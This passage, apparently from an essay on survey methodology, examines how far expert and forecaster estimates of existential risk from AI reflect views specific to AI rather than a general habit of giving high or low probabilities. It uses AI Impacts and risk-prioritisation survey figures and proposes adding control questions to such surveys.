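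Estimates can also agree without being independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports AI models' answers to that AI Impacts question, asked word for word. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include many published estimates of this risk, so asking a hundred more models would add little evidence about the risk itself.

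### Surveys that report only AI estimates

AI Impacts published a fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

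These figures show that high estimates are common among the AI researchers who replied. They don't show whether the quarter who gave 25% or more resemble A or B, and they can't show whether respondents think AI is more dangerous than nuclear war.

The rise in the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% is also ambiguous. Researchers may have become more worried about AI or more pessimistic about everything, or people who are more pessimistic in general may have been more willing to answer. Asking for an estimate of asteroid risk in both years would have helped distinguish these explanations. The doubling may also exaggerate the change. With 51% of answers at 10% or above, the median would drop below 10% if slightly more than 1% of respondents switched from 10% to 5%.

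The organisers do check their results, but mostly for other problems. The journal report on the 2023 survey, whose authors include Korzekwa of AI Impacts, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the differences the organisers could observe, but these did not include how pessimistic the non-respondents were about catastrophes in general.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent also answered a second, similar question about extremely bad outcomes, as a check on their views. The second question can catch a slip or a misreading, but it can't distinguish A from B, since both would presumably give high answers to two questions about AI.

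A reader who has only an expert's AI estimate, and none of their estimates for other risks, can only rely on the average pattern across respondents. Suppose an unknown respondent gives 12% when the median is 3%. If AI and non-AI estimates correlate at 0.4 on the log scale, with equal loadings, the best guess is that the respondent's general tendency to give high estimates accounts for 40% of the fourfold gap on that scale. Removing that part gives 6.9%. If the correlation is 0.9, the result is 3.4%. Without knowing the correlation, it is hard to say, even roughly, how much of a single AI estimate reflects beliefs specific to AI.

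*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks from AI, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming no additional safety measures, they gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

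The threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower here than in the XPT. A million deaths qualified, but so did a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The five answer boxes could also inflate all 24 averages together, because an expert with no clear view who spreads the points evenly will put 20% on catastrophe for every risk, even without feeling pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

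The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It covers chance variation between samples of similar experts, but not the effect of which kinds of experts the study attracted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that experts who put themselves forward may be more concerned than others. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 took part. The rest of the panel, about 40%, seems to have come through a public self-nomination form and professional networks.

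Each expert also rated only the risks in their own areas, so the averages for different risks come from different people. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so an analyst could check whether the experts who give high figures for misinformation also do so for AI weapons. But all 24 risks come from AI, so even a very strong correlation between them would not show what the same experts think about a supereruption.

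### Low figures

A low AI estimate needs the same treatment. Suppose forecaster C, also invented, gives AI 0.3%, nuclear war 0.4%, pathogens 0.1% and natural causes 0.005%. Every figure is a tenth of the panel's median, so nothing suggests that C has a special reason to be relaxed about AI. Half removal raises C's AI figure to 0.95%, and full removal raises it to 3%. If C's low estimates come from real knowledge, such as how societies have recovered from past disasters, these adjustments make the figure less accurate, as they would for A.

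The same formula applies to panels of sceptics and panels of worriers. If the members' average shared level is −0.5, a typical estimate of 3% becomes about 0.95%, and adding a thousand similar people will not correct this shift. A reader who discounts AI safety researchers' estimates because of who chooses that career has the same reason to ask what kind of person becomes a superforecaster.

The general level can explain very little of the most extreme estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Measured in odds, 99% is about 3,200 times the invented panel's 3%. If a general multiplier with equal loadings were responsible, the same person would have to put the chance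 of a catastrophe from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about 62%. Hardly anyone believes that, so an estimate of 99% must mostly reflect views about AI. An estimate of zero can't be adjusted, because any multiple of zero is zero, so the only remedy is to ask what small number the person would accept instead.

Unfamiliarity with AI safety may explain some of the low estimates. Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and students, and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. About 63% of the whole group had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. The survey doesn't show that learning these arguments makes people's estimates more accurate, since people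 may have read about AI safety because they were already worried, and only 10% of those Field contacted replied.

### Cheap improvements to surveys

Adding a few more questions to surveys would greatly reduce most of these problems. Karger said of extinction forecasts that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so survey organisers have good reason to test their respondents as well as their questions.

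The most useful addition would be the control questions suggested earlier, about pleasant and unpleasant events with known rates. If A puts a person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning at 1 in 90,000, that is 3.3 times too high, and A's estimates for catastrophes exceed the panel's by the same factor. One such answer could be an accident, but several would be good evidence for removing the general level. The events' probabilities should range from about one in ten to one in a million, because a person who estimates 10% chances well may estimate 0.001% chances very badly.

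| A's answers to control questions | Likeliest source of the high general level | Adjustment to the AI figure |
|---|---|---|
| Too high for pleasant and unpleasant events alike | Number habit | Remove most of it |
| Too high for unpleasant events only | Pessimism | Remove most of it |
| About right for both | A belief about catastrophes in particular, which may be knowledge | Remove little until someone has checked A's reasons |

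Five control questions would not be enough to correct one person's estimates precisely. If someone's errors on single questions are typically half an order of magnitude, the average of five is still uncertain by a factor of about 1.7, and the average of ten by about 1.4. Across a panel of several hundred people, though, these personal errors would largely cancel. Even a handful of control questions could then show whether the members overstate small chances as a group, which cannot be learned just by adding more people to the panel.

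Organisers could also ask for the AI estimate twice, once as a percentage and once as odds. If A answers 12% and, ten questions later, 1 in 5,000, working out whether to divide the 12% by 1.8 or 3.3 is pointless. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings to respondents at random, so it could easily add a second format.

The third improvement is to ask each respondent about several dangers and publish the answers with one anonymous row per person. Nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural causes would be enough to start with, and a question about catastrophe from all causes except AI would avoid counting AI twice. Organisers short of space could ask a random half of the respondents the asteroid question. With 1,580 respondents, that would still give 790 pairs of answers, enough to measure a correlation of 0.4 to within about 0.06.
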